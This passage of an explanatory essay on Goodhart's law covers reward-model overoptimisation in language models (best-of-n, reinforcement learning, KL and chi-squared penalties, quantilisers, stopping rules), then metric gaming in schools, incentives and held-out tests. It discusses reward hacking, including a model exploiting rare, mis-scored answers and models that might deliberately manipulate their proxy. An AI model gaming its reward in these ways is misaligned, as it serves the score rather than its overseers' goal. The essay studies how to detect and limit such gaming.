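To compare different amounts of optimisation, Gao and colleagues measured how far it had moved the language model from its original behaviour. They used the *KL divergence*, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of

log(probability under the new model / probability under the original model)

If a user discards all but a fraction q of the possible answers and leaves the rest in proportion, each remaining answer becomes 1/q times as likely, so the KL divergence is log(1/q). For best-of-n it is slightly less than log n, because the best of n answers is not always in the top 1/n of all answers:

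KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, this is about 1.4 for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. The formula depends only on n, not on the model or the metric. Each doubling of n adds at most about 0.7, so pressure rises slowly even when the compute used to generate answers rises quickly.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods of optimisation. Reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n to reach the same gold score and to pass the peak gold score. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods looked more alike when compared at the same proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

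### Finding the peak of the curve

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and R the gain in gold score over the original model. Two formulas fitted the results well:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early benefit of optimisation and β how quickly that benefit disappears. Each method has its own α and β. For best-of-n, R peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, R peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

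With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are not from the experiment, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.

| Answers per question (n) | KL divergence | Distance d | Gain in the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 2.4 | 1.56 | 0.95 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is rather flat. Thirty answers do as well as a thousand, and ten already give 83% of the possible gain. So someone who is unsure where the peak lies loses little by stopping early, and doesn't have to produce the extra answers.

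To locate the peak, a user needs to measure the goal at two or more values of n. Dividing the best-of-n formula by d gives a straight line, R/d = α − βd, so two measurements are enough to calculate α and β. Measurement errors can shift the calculated peak a long way. If the user measures the gain correctly at n = 10 but overstates it by 5% at n = 100, the calculated stopping point is about 410 instead of 147. Because the curve is flat near its peak, this mistake would lose less than 2% of the gain.

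Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then fitted an experiment that went up to 60,000. This is better evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen, but the experiments used one type of task and language models from the GPT-3 family, which are much weaker than current ones. Gao and colleagues also warn that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

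The curves average over many questions and can be badly wrong for a single one. When asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the language model answered "A sponge" at n = 10, with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, the winning answer was about a tornado and scored −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was about a pothole and scored 0.55. Someone who tested only this question would conclude that the most extreme optimisation was best.

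The gold model is also an imperfect metric, since it rated the pothole answer above the riddle's usual solution. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment captures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, not any gap between the gold model's labels and what people want. A real user may therefore have to stop optimising earlier than such a curve suggests.

### How a better proxy moves the peak

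Larger proxies tolerated more optimisation. In reinforcement learning, α stayed roughly constant as the proxy grew, while β fell smoothly. The position of the peak is sensitive to β. With α = 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises the maximum gain from about 1.4 to 1.8.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, whereas using four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it performed better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This last result is tentative because Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes of language model.

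Developers can also retrain the proxy on fresh comparisons during optimisation. If they do this in k equal stages and α and β stay the same, the formula for reinforcement learning gives an additional gain of βd log k, or about 1.4βd for four stages. The calculation assumes that distances add up across stages, and it must fail if the stages become too short. Retraining does not change α, which Gao and colleagues connect with ordinary noise. They attribute most of β to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, an extremal failure that fresh comparisons can reduce.

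### Stopping without measuring the goal

A user who cannot measure the goal during optimisation may still know roughly how much the metric could differ from it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) use an upper limit on this difference to derive a rule for when to stop. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The possible points form a solid with flat faces. The metric and the goal each correspond to a direction in this space, and θ is the angle between them.

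Inside the solid, the quickest way to raise the metric is to move in its direction. If θ is below 90 degrees, this also raises the goal. At a face, the system has to slide along the surface instead. The metric then rises more slowly, and the goal may begin to fall.

Let φ be the angle between the direction of travel and the metric's direction. The metric rises at cos φ times its maximum rate. The goal's direction may differ from the metric's by up to θ, so the goal could be falling if φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which happens when cos φ is less than sin θ. The user should therefore stop when the metric's rate of increase, per unit of change in behaviour, drops below sin θ times its maximum. A less trustworthy metric has a larger θ and so requires an earlier stop. The limit is 17% of the maximum rate when θ is 10 degrees, 50% when it is 30 degrees, and 87% when it is 60 degrees.

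Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small simulated environments such as grids and decision trees. Without early stopping, the goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented this every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This loss is large because the user has to stop as soon as *any* goal within the angle θ would begin to fall, even if most such goals would still be rising. The researchers generated the rewards at random, so the 19.3% is not an estimate for real metrics.

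They also knew both rewards and could calculate θ, which most users cannot do. A θ that is too large only makes the user stop earlier than necessary, but with one that is too small, the goal may fall as far as it would have without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expensive expert judgements. But a metric may look accurate on all the behaviour anyone has seen and still be far from the goal elsewhere. Before officials in Hanoi offered money for rat tails, the number of tails would have been an excellent measure of the number of dead rats. An estimate of θ from that period would have been much too small, because nobody was yet cutting tails off live rats.

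The rule is also hard to apply to a large AI system, because measuring how often the system takes each action in each state may take a lot of resources and be inaccurate. The rule is most suitable when a fall in the goal would be much worse than a missed improvement.

### Why a KL penalty may not be enough

Many developers set the stopping point indirectly, by subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. Training then settles where the added penalty would outweigh any further gain in score. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score, though they caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

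Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail completely if the metric's errors have a heavy tail. Suppose, for example, that the original model gives a certain answer once in 100 million attempts, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 10,000 points above average. A new model gives this answer 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by 100 points, although it is no more useful than the original. Its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.13, less than the 0.19 that comes from choosing the better of two answers, so it incurs almost no penalty.

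With light tails, this trick gains very little. If scores followed a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, an answer that rare would be about 5.6 points above average, and producing it 1% of the time would raise the average score by 0.06. The KL penalty grows with the logarithm of an answer's rarity, so it can limit errors that grow equally slowly with rarity, but not errors that grow much faster.

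Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They expect that future sources of reward could have heavier tails, since heavy tails are common in real-world settings. But light tails are not enough protection. If the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed, the noise never gives a user a reason to stop optimising, yet the gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. As they point out, something other than ordinary noise must have been involved.

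### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a different penalty. They start with a *base policy*, the ordinary behaviour that people had in mind when they chose the metric. A metric is an r-correlated proxy if it correlates with the goal under that behaviour, with a positive correlation of r. They define reward hacking as optimising such a metric and doing worse on the goal than the base policy.

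One example is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars try to improve the flow of traffic. The goal is to shorten total commuting time, and the metric is average speed. The two are closely correlated under normal human driving, but optimising average speed without a penalty broke the correlation and made commuting times longer than before. The same pattern appeared in simulations of pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in training a language model from human feedback.

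The penalty uses the χ² ("chi-squared") divergence between the new and old frequencies of each state and action. It is the average, under the base policy, of (new frequency / old frequency − 1)². The χ² divergence increases much more than KL when rare behaviour becomes common. In the example of the mistaken answer, it would be about 10,000, while the KL divergence would be 0.13.

A simplified version of the guarantee, for a single choice, shows how it works. Let m be the metric's gain, g the goal's gain, both in standard deviations under the base policy, and D the square root of the χ² divergence. Then

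g ≥ rm − √(1 − r²) × √(D² − m²)

The first term is the gain expected from the correlation. The second is the most that the unrelated part of the goal could lose when behaviour moves a distance D. The goal is certain to improve if m/D exceeds √(1 − r²). If we treat r as the cosine of an angle, this condition is the same as Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule, except that this one gives most weight to behaviour that is common under the base policy.

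Suppose a user knows only that a score is normally distributed and how strongly it correlates with the goal. To guarantee that the selected options are better than average, the correlation must be at least 0.60 when selecting the top half, 0.81 for the top tenth and 0.96 for the top hundredth. The scholarship test's correlation of 0.5 is too low for any of these guarantees, but selecting by it still works at every level because its errors are normal and independent of learning. A weak metric's correlation therefore justifies very little selection by itself. To select more strictly, users need to know something about the errors or measure the goal among the options they select.

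In the experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, penalising departures from the base policy's frequencies of states and actions improved the true reward in every environment. The usual KL penalty compares only the probabilities of actions and was difficult to tune in some environments. The χ² version was also less sensitive to the strength of the penalty. But the user still needs a base policy and an estimate of r to set that strength. If the estimate is too high, the penalty will be too weak, and if the base policy is poor, a policy that improves on it may still be poor.

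### Choosing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor designed the *quantiliser*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced in *New paper* (2015). It requires no estimate of how closely the metric tracks the goal. MIRI gives the example of an AI system that tries to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts with a base distribution of actions that people consider reasonably safe. It ranks them by the metric, keeps the best fraction q, and chooses among these at random, in proportion to how common they were in the base distribution.

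A quantiliser makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If harm is never negative, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, or ten times for q = 0.1. Suppose a school district ranks teachers' existing lesson plans by their predicted test scores, and those plans lose an average of one hour of geometry a year. A plan chosen by a 0.1-quantiliser would lose at most ten hours a year on average, however misleading the predictions were. Choosing the plan with the highest predicted score could select the one plan that drops geometry altogether.

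Lowering q gives higher scores but weaker protection. At q = 0.02, the limit is 50 hours, which is useless if the timetable contains only 36 hours of geometry. To choose q, the district needs to know the average harm of existing plans and how much harm it would tolerate. If it could accept an average loss of five hours, q should be at least 0.2.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, because it can't make any option more than n times as likely as in a single draw. Best-of-10 and a 0.1-quantiliser therefore share the same bound on expected harm. Within that bound, the quantiliser chooses an option at the 95th percentile of the metric on average, compared with about the 91st for best-of-10. But best-of-10 needs only ten options, and someone who picks the best of ten proposals from a trusted source has much of the same protection.

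The bound is only as good as the base distribution. *when to use quantilization* defends relying on human behaviour by arguing that people may forget to penalise some failures but should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. That seems reasonable for familiar tasks but much less so for tasks nobody has done before. Repetition can also undermine the bound. If a system quantilises each of ten successive steps separately with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions could become up to ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution. Ranking and selecting complete plans avoids this problem.

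### Stopping when the goal falls

Neth's rule, to stop when things get worse, requires the least knowledge in advance. The user optimises the best available metric until that point, then looks for a better one and repeats the process. The rule does not guarantee an improvement, because optimising the metric may harm the goal from the first step.

Delays make it less reliable. If pupils' interest in mathematics declines a year after their school introduces repetitive drill, the district will have continued a year too long. Neth also notes that the goal can fall for reasons unrelated to the metric. An epidemic that closes schools might lead the district to abandon a policy that was working. Conversely, an influx of good teachers could hide the harm from a bad policy. Keeping a few schools outside the policy would help separate its effects from these other influences.

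How much damage occurs before the user notices depends on the shape of the curve. In the best-of-n illustration, going from 147 answers to 1,000 reduces the gain by only 5%, which is hard to detect but does little harm. Skalse and colleagues describe other experiments in which the true reward collapsed suddenly while the proxy continued to rise. Frequent checks are much more important in such cases, and so is the ability to undo the optimisation. A developer can return to a saved copy of a model, and someone using best-of-n can reduce n, but a school cannot give its pupils back a lost year. Neth adds that with an AI system the rule also assumes that people will be able to switch the system off.

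If the district can measure the goal even a few times, it should do so before committing to a plan. It could try three kinds of lesson plan in a few classes each: plans chosen at random, plans with the best predicted score out of five, and plans with the best out of fifty. Teachers would then assess the pupils' mathematics independently of the test. If the best-of-five classes learn more than the others, the district should stop at five, whether or not Gao and colleagues' formula applies to schools. If it cannot assess the pupils until years later, choosing at random from the better plans already in use is safer than adopting the plan with the highest predicted score.

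## Setting the stakes when people can game the score

A school district that knows how far to optimise still has to decide how much should depend on the score. Pupils and teachers will react to that decision. If they all raised their scores by the same amount, the district could subtract it, as the statistician does in Hennessy and Goodhart's model. But only some families can afford tutors, so part of the gap between two scores reflects how well people game them.

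### A score that gets worse as its weight rises

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that a decision-maker with this problem should give the score less weight than the data seem to justify. In the model, each person has two traits. *Quality*, which the decision-maker wants to know, is the score the person would get if nothing depended on it. *Gaming ability* is how far the person raises the score for a given reward, whether through skill, money or a lack of scruples.

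Suppose the district wants each pupil's scholarship to match the pupil's quality, and announces that every extra point on the test will add w points to the award. Raising the score by b costs a pupil b²/(2 × gaming ability) and adds wb to the award, so the pupil stops at b = w × gaming ability. If we measure everything from the average, then

score = quality + w × gaming ability

award = w × score

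The award differs from quality by w² × gaming ability − (1 − w) × quality. If the two traits are independent and each has a variance of 1, the average squared error, or loss, is

loss = (1 − w)² + w⁴

The first term is the loss from responding too little to real differences in quality, and the second is the loss from rewarding gaming. The variances are illustrative, and Frankel and Kartik use the same ones in their example.

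| Weight w | Correlation of score with quality | Weight the data would then justify | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A district that studied the scores before rewarding them would find that they matched quality exactly, and would choose a weight of 1. Pupils would then game the test so much that the awards would be no more accurate than giving everyone the same amount. If the district re-fitted the weight to each year's data, it would move to 0.5, then 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and eventually settle at 0.68, where re-fitting gives the same weight again.

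The best weight is lower, at 0.59. At 0.68, the district is already making the best use of the scores it has, so a small cut in the weight barely worsens the fit. But the cut also makes pupils game less, which makes the scores a better measure. For a small enough cut, this gain is larger than the loss in fit.

The district has to commit to a weight of 0.59, even though that will look too low every time it checks. Once pupils have prepared for 0.59, the data justify 0.74, and switching to it would reduce that year's loss from 0.29 to 0.26. But pupils would then expect the same the following year and game more.

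In this example, commitment reduces the loss by only about 9% compared with re-fitting. Frankel and Kartik show that the gain can be far larger in extreme cases where the people who game most are nearly always those of lowest quality. They describe their model as deliberately stylised and their point as qualitative, so the figures are a better guide to the direction of the correction than to its size.

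### Is a metric that nobody acts on useless?

One objection to low stakes is that a metric exists to inform decisions, so one that stays accurate only because nobody acts on it is worthless. The table partly supports this. At a weight of zero the score is perfectly accurate, but the loss is 1 because every pupil gets the same award. The weight that makes the score most accurate is therefore different from the one that makes it most useful.

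But the objection supports only some use of the score. A weight of 0.3 is enough to halve the loss, and it leaves the correlation at 0.96. The district gives up some accuracy to make better awards, which is worthwhile until the weight reaches 0.59.

A score can also inform decisions that the people it measures have no reason to influence. Manheim suggests that an employer could use performance measures to pair people who are doing well with those who are falling behind, instead of using them to set bonuses. He compares some measures to a noise from a car engine, which is rarely enough to identify the fault but gives the driver a reason to look for one. The pairing works only if people believe the score will not affect their pay, and if being singled out for help does not feel like a penalty.

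### The size of the prize

The stakes also depend on how much pupils value the scholarship. If it becomes twice as valuable to them, they will game twice as much at any given weight, and the loss becomes (1 − w)² + 4w⁴. The best weight falls to 0.42, with a loss of 0.46. A weight of 1 now gives a loss of 4, so a district that gave the scores full weight would do much worse than one that ignored them. If the scholarship instead becomes half as valuable, the best weight rises to 0.77 and the loss falls to 0.14. A user can therefore rely more heavily on a gameable score when it is attached to something people want less.

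Frankel and Kartik prove that when quality and gaming ability are unrelated, the best weight is always between 79% and 100% of the weight that repeated re-fitting settles on. It is furthest below that weight when gaming is easy or the prize is large. As a rough guide, a district that cannot estimate either trait can re-fit until the weight stops changing, then cut it by up to about a fifth. When a decision rests on several measures, Frankel and Kartik suggest cutting the weight most on those that are easiest to game. A credit score, for example, might rely more on the length of someone's credit history and less on how much of their available credit they use, if the history is harder to manipulate.

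The advice can reverse if the district values gaming ability, perhaps because pupils who work hard to master a test also do well at university. In the example, the best weight is higher than the re-fitted one if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the district wants to match. A higher weight may also make sense if preparing for the test teaches useful mathematics, a benefit the model leaves out because it treats all preparation as gaming. The weight should be lower still if preparation wastes pupils' time and the district cares about that.

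### Who can keep a weight low

This strategy works only for someone whose choice of weight changes how people behave. A large search engine can discourage websites from manipulating its rankings if it gives less weight to the features they manipulate. But applicants to small colleges prepare for all the colleges at once, so a college that underweights an entrance test admits slightly worse students and hardly reduces gaming. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect competing colleges to end up at the re-fitted weight, and admissions to become less accurate as competition increases.

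An intermediary can sometimes make the commitment for the decision-maker. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2025) models an organisation that sees several features of a person, combines them into a score and passes on only the score, which the decision-maker can use however seems best. The most accurate scoring rule underweights some features, to discourage people from distorting them, and overweights others, so that the score is right on average. Ball finds that the decision-maker prefers this to seeing all the features, because a decision-maker who saw them could not resist using them fully. Credit bureaus and exam boards are well placed to do this if they do not also publish the raw data.

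### When some of the work is unmeasured

High stakes can do harm even if nobody can fake the score, because they affect how people divide their time. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Supporters expect such pay to make teachers work harder, but opponents expect them to drop whatever the test omits, such as curiosity and clear writing.

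Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary is content to work 40 hours a week and will divide them as the school asks. Pupils need both tested and untested skills, and the value of the teaching is the square root of the product of the hours spent on each. Twenty hours on each gives a value of 20. If the school adds any bonus for test scores, however small, an hour on tested skills pays the teacher more than an hour on untested ones. The teacher then spends all 40 hours on tested skills, and the value falls to zero. It stays at zero even if the bonus is large enough to make the teacher work 45 hours, because all 45 go to tested skills.

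Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best whenever the unmeasured work is essential and the worker finds an hour on one task as tiring as an hour on the other. This holds even for workers who don't mind risk, so the result doesn't depend on the usual argument that bonuses make income uncertain. But it does require people to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, because a fixed salary would achieve nothing if teachers worked only when the school paid by results.

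The conclusion is less extreme if the tasks compete only partly. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus amounts to

bonus = value of an hour on the measured task − (value of an hour on the unmeasured task × hours displaced)

If an hour on tested skills is worth 10 and an hour on untested skills is worth 8, and each extra tested hour displaces half an untested one, the bonus should be 10 − 4 = 6. If each extra tested hour instead displaces a full untested hour worth 12, the formula gives −2. The school would then want to penalise high scores, but teachers can always lower scores without effort, so it should pay no bonus. If each tested hour makes the untested skills easier to teach, and so adds half an hour of that work at 8 an hour, the bonus should be 14, more than the tested hour is worth by itself.

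The school can also split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, and offer strong incentives only for the first. One teacher could teach the tested basics and receive a bonus, while a colleague on a fixed salary taught everything else. This protects the untested work, but someone still has to decide how many hours each teacher gets, and a head teacher whose own pay depends on the test may give most of them to the teacher of the tested basics.

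Holmstrom and Milgrom point to several business patterns that fit their theory. For instance, electronics firms were more likely to employ their own salespeople instead of independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. The theory predicts this because employees usually have weaker incentives than independent agents. But the pattern does not directly test whether weaker incentives produced better work.

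### Using several metrics

Adding a second metric can cover work that the first one omits and make gaming harder. Manheim argues that even a rough measure of a neglected subject, such as hours spent on art, reduces the pressure to drop that subject completely.

Suppose the district bases scholarships on the average of two tests, each of which would measure quality exactly if nobody gamed it. If one trick raises both scores at once, the lowest possible loss is still 0.29. If pupils have to game each test separately, but the same pupils are good at both, it falls to 0.14. If skill at gaming one test is unrelated to skill at gaming the other, it falls to 0.09.

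*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes how the law firm Clifford Chance stopped basing bonuses only on billable hours and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. The paper recommends keeping such measures separate where possible, because a single total hides too much. Manheim describes school rankings in which diverse areas had worse overall results than others, even though they served every group of pupils better. Awarding a bonus or a scholarship still requires a single decision, so someone has to weigh the measures against each other, openly or not.

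Each new measure costs money and has its own loopholes for the designer to find. It may also leave people unsure what to work on, and in schools, extra tests take time away from lessons.

Gans and Kominers argue in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* that making a metric harder to game can increase gaming when scores determine prices or wages, because people start to trust the metric more. In the scholarship model, suppose an hour of cramming adds 3.2 points to a score. Re-fitting then settles at a weight of 0.2, and a pupil with a gaming ability of 1 crams for 0.63 hours. If a better test reduces the gain to 1.4 points an hour, the weight rises to 0.5 and the same pupil crams for 0.71 hours. The awards become more accurate, but pupils waste more time. Gans and Kominers find that this does not happen when people are ranked by score for a fixed number of places.

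### Secret, delayed and random criteria

People cannot aim at a metric they don't know, but they may still work towards the goal if they understand it. In Manheim's example, pupils don't know the questions on an exam but know that it will cover algebra, so they study algebra. If they didn't know the subject either, the exam would give them no reason to study anything in particular.

Secrecy can make matters worse if it fails for only some people. Suppose anyone who knows the criteria can add 2 points to their score. If everyone knows them, the comparison between pupils is unaffected. If a random half of the pupils find out, the leak adds a variance of 1 to the scores, as much as quality contributes in the scholarship example. In reality, the pupils who find out will tend to have well-connected parents or a teacher who used to mark the exam, so secrecy adds to the advantages they already have.

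Secret criteria are also unfair to people who never try to game them. A pupil who loses a scholarship cannot check whether the district applied its rule correctly, or challenge an unreasonable one. Manheim notes that the law sometimes requires transparency, and that public authorities have a greater duty to be fair than private firms do. A district can avoid most of this unfairness by publishing the syllabus and marking scheme and keeping only the questions secret until the exam, so that pupils know what counts but cannot learn the answers in advance.

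Another option is to choose the metric after people have acted. The organisation using it can then disregard any measure that people have obviously manipulated, and explain openly how it made the decision. But whoever chooses may pick the measure that favours a friend or justifies a decision already made. Manheim suggests limiting the choice to dropping or reweighting parts of a formula announced in advance, and having an uninvolved third party make it. Feedback still arrives late, so people learn less from it about how to improve.

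With randomisation, nobody chooses what is tested. If the district draws one of four topics by lot after the teaching has finished, a teacher who drills a single topic has only a one-in-four chance that it will be the one tested. Two equally good pupils may still get different scores because the draw suited one of them, which many people will consider unfair.

Randomising the weight of a single score works less well. Suppose the district announces a lottery that gives scores a 59% chance of counting fully and a 41% chance of not counting at all. If pupils respond to the average weight, they game as much as they would under a fixed weight of 0.59. But the loss is 0.62 instead of 0.29, because the district over-reacts to the scores in some years and ignores them in others. Randomness is more useful when it prevents people from knowing which of several things to game. Frankel and Kartik cite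 work by Ederer, Holden and Meyer in which random reward schemes reduce gaming and improve effort when a job has several tasks.

### Human judgement and fixed targets

A person can notice things that no formula covers. Manheim gives the example of programmers who rate one another's work and are unlikely to reward a colleague for fast but careless code. Rating takes time, though, and it invites a different kind of gaming, in which people flatter their raters or try to look busy. If colleagues compete for a fixed pot of money, they also have a reason to mark each other down. A manager who can overrule the numbers at will may use them only to justify a favourite's promotion. A district that lets teachers adjust test-based decisions could require them to write down their reasons before they see whom the score would pick.

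It can also reward pupils or schools for reaching a standard instead of paying for every extra point. According to Manheim, salespeople with a bonus for hitting a set target are less likely to alienate customers than those paid to sell as much as possible. But a fixed target concentrates the stakes at one point. Thomas and Uminsky report that when English emergency departments had waiting-time targets in the 2000s, some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to find extra staff, made patients wait outside in ambulances, or put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Limits can become targets too. After regulators capped the hours that airline crews could work, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as they could.

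### Can a public metric stay at low stakes?

The person who publishes a metric controls only part of the stakes, because anyone else who sees it can act on it. Manheim gives the example of a UK phonics check meant to find six-year-olds at risk of reading difficulties, which soon became a way to grade teachers and schools. Psychiatric diagnoses in the United States exist to guide treatment, but insurers also use them to decide what to pay for. If an insurer covers panic disorder but not generalised anxiety, a clinician whose patient cannot afford care has a strong reason to record panic disorder.

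Outsiders who use the score can also harm its original user. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that letting more observers see people's actions can worsen the information that existing observers get. Suppose the district publishes its scores, a college takes them at face value, and pupils care as much about the college's opinion as about the scholarship. Pupils then raise their scores by (w + 1) × gaming ability. The district's best weight falls from 0.59 to 0.32, and its loss rises from 0.29 to 0.64. The score's correlation with quality would be only 0.71 even if the district stopped using it.

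A label such as "for information only" does not prevent this. The publisher can keep the stakes low only by withholding what outsiders would need to rank people or schools. For example, the district could publish only one average for all its schools. Parents cannot use that figure to choose a school, and no school can gain much by manipulating it. However, parents whose local school is failing may not find out, which is a serious objection when nobody else is likely to tell them.

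If the district publishes results for each school, it can reduce the harm by leaving the parts of the test that are easiest to game out of the published score. Publishing several measures without a total helps less than it might seem, because a newspaper can add them up.

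## Keeping a second measure out of the optimisation

Whatever stakes the district chooses, it cannot tell from the scores alone how much of any rise is real. A *held-out measure* can help. This is another measure of the same goal that nobody uses to select, train or reward. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends optimising on one proxy and estimating the result from another whose error is independent. Machine learning researchers do this when they set aside some data for testing.

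### Two equally weak tests

Suppose the district gives its scholarship to the best of 100 pupils, using the earlier test in which learning has a variance of 1 and noise a variance of 3. The winner scores about 5.0 on average but has expected learning of only 1.25. The district then gives the winner a check test that is just as noisy, but whose errors are unrelated to those of the first test. The winner's expected score on the check test is 1.25, the same as their expected learning.

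The check test played no part in choosing the winners, so their luck on it averages zero, as it does among all pupils. It is therefore unbiased for the winners, unlike the scholarship test, even though it is just as weak.

Dividing 5.0 by 4 would also give 1.25, but only if the noise were normally distributed and the district knew both variances. The check test requires neither condition. With the rare marking errors from the earlier example, dividing the top score among 1,000 pupils by 4 gives 2.3, although the top scorer's learning averages only 0.7. A separately marked check test gives about 0.7, even if the district doesn't know about the marking errors.

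The check test is right on average but imprecise for a single winner. The winner's check score has a standard deviation of about 1.9, so roughly a quarter of winners would score below the average pupil. If a hundred schools each awarded a scholarship this way, the winners' average check score would typically be within about 0.2 of their average learning. The check is therefore much better for judging a selection procedure than for judging one pupil. For one pupil, the best estimate of learning is the sum of the two scores divided by 5, so even someone who scores 5 on both tests has expected learning of only 2.

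If the district selected by the average of the two tests instead of holding the check test back, the winner's expected learning would rise from 1.25 to about 1.59, but no independent check would remain. A district that wants both benefits could select on both tests and give a third to a sample of winners. The third test need not cover every pupil, since it is only used to estimate an average.

### Errors that both tests share

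The argument fails if the two tests make the same mistakes. Suppose both use multiple-choice questions, and skill at these accounts for 1 of the 3 units of noise variance in each. The winner is then likely to be good at multiple choice, and this helps on the check test too. The expected check score rises to 2.5, twice the winner's learning. In general, if s is the variance of the shared error, then

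expected check score = scholarship score × (1 + s)/4

When all the noise is shared, s = 3 and the check repeats the winning score of 5.0. Shared noise also raises the correlation between the tests, from 0.25 at s = 0 to 0.5 at s = 1, so close agreement does not show that the check is sound.

Errors that were independent when the district chose its tests may later become correlated. For example, a tutor who teaches general exam technique raises scores on both tests and so creates a shared error. If the second test mostly covers topics that schools have dropped to make room for those on the first, it will instead understate what pupils have learned overall.

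### Choosing a winner by the check test

A committee with ten finalists and unused check scores will be tempted to look at the scores. Suppose it shortlists the top 10 of 100 pupils by the scholarship test and gives the award to the one with the highest check score. The winner's learning now averages about 1.5, up from 1.25 before. But their check score averages about 3.9, so it now overstates their learning by 2.4 points, because luck on the check test helped to decide the award.

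The same thing happens less visibly if the committee rejects a winner with a disappointing check score and moves on to the runner-up. The check test is then part of the selection, even if nobody has announced that it counts.

### Score inflation

Schools provide the fullest evidence about what happens to a held-out measure when people are under pressure to raise another one. Koretz (2008), in *Measuring Up*, defines *score inflation* as a rise in scores without a matching rise in proficiency. In his example, an employer tests job applicants on 40 words to estimate the size of their vocabularies, but someone teaches them those words just before the test. The words were well chosen and the applicants do know them, but their scores no longer indicate how many other words they know. An applicant who knows half the words of that difficulty might now score 40, but would score about 20 on a fresh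 set of 40 words.

Koretz divides test preparation into seven kinds. Teaching more, working harder and working more effectively should produce gains that also appear on other tests, but cheating should not. *Reallocation* moves time towards tested material, *alignment* does so to match official standards, and *coaching* concentrates on details of the test itself. Each of these last three can produce real learning, inflated scores or both. The result of reallocation depends on how much the neglected material matters to the subject. Koretz therefore rejects the common belief that aligning a test with the curriculum protects it from score inflation.

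Coaching is harder to detect. A pupil who learns to eliminate implausible answers can gain marks on equations without understanding them any better, but only when the questions are multiple choice. If the check test also used multiple choice, coaching would inflate both scores, and comparing them would not reveal the inflation.

### The Texas comparison

Texas began full statewide use of its own test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), in 1994. Pupils had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the results affected evaluations of teachers and principals, and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with the state's results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples schools across the country.

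NAEP suits the role of a held-out measure because it carries no consequences for pupils or teachers and reports no scores for individual pupils or schools. Each pupil also answers only some of the questions, so the test can cover far more of a subject than one pupil could attempt. By contrast, teachers gave the TAAS to their own pupils. The state published the questions afterwards, and the next year's were much the same.

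Klein and colleagues measured each gain in standard deviations of pupils' scores. On this scale, a Tennessee experiment with smaller classes raised third-grade reading by about 0.25. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading in Texas rose by 0.31 to 0.49 on the TAAS, depending on the pupils' racial or ethnic group, but by 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP, which was close to the gain nationwide. The contrast was similar in eighth-grade mathematics.

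Fourth-grade mathematics was the exception. Texas gained between 0.25 and 0.43 on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, clearly more than the country as a whole. The TAAS gains were larger, but much of the improvement seems to have been real.

The two tests also gave different results on inequality. In 1998 the gap between black and white fourth-graders in reading was one standard deviation on NAEP and had widened slightly since 1994. On TAAS it was about half as large and shrinking fast. A ceiling on TAAS scores may explain some of this difference, but it would also have held down the gains, so it cannot explain why the gains were so large.

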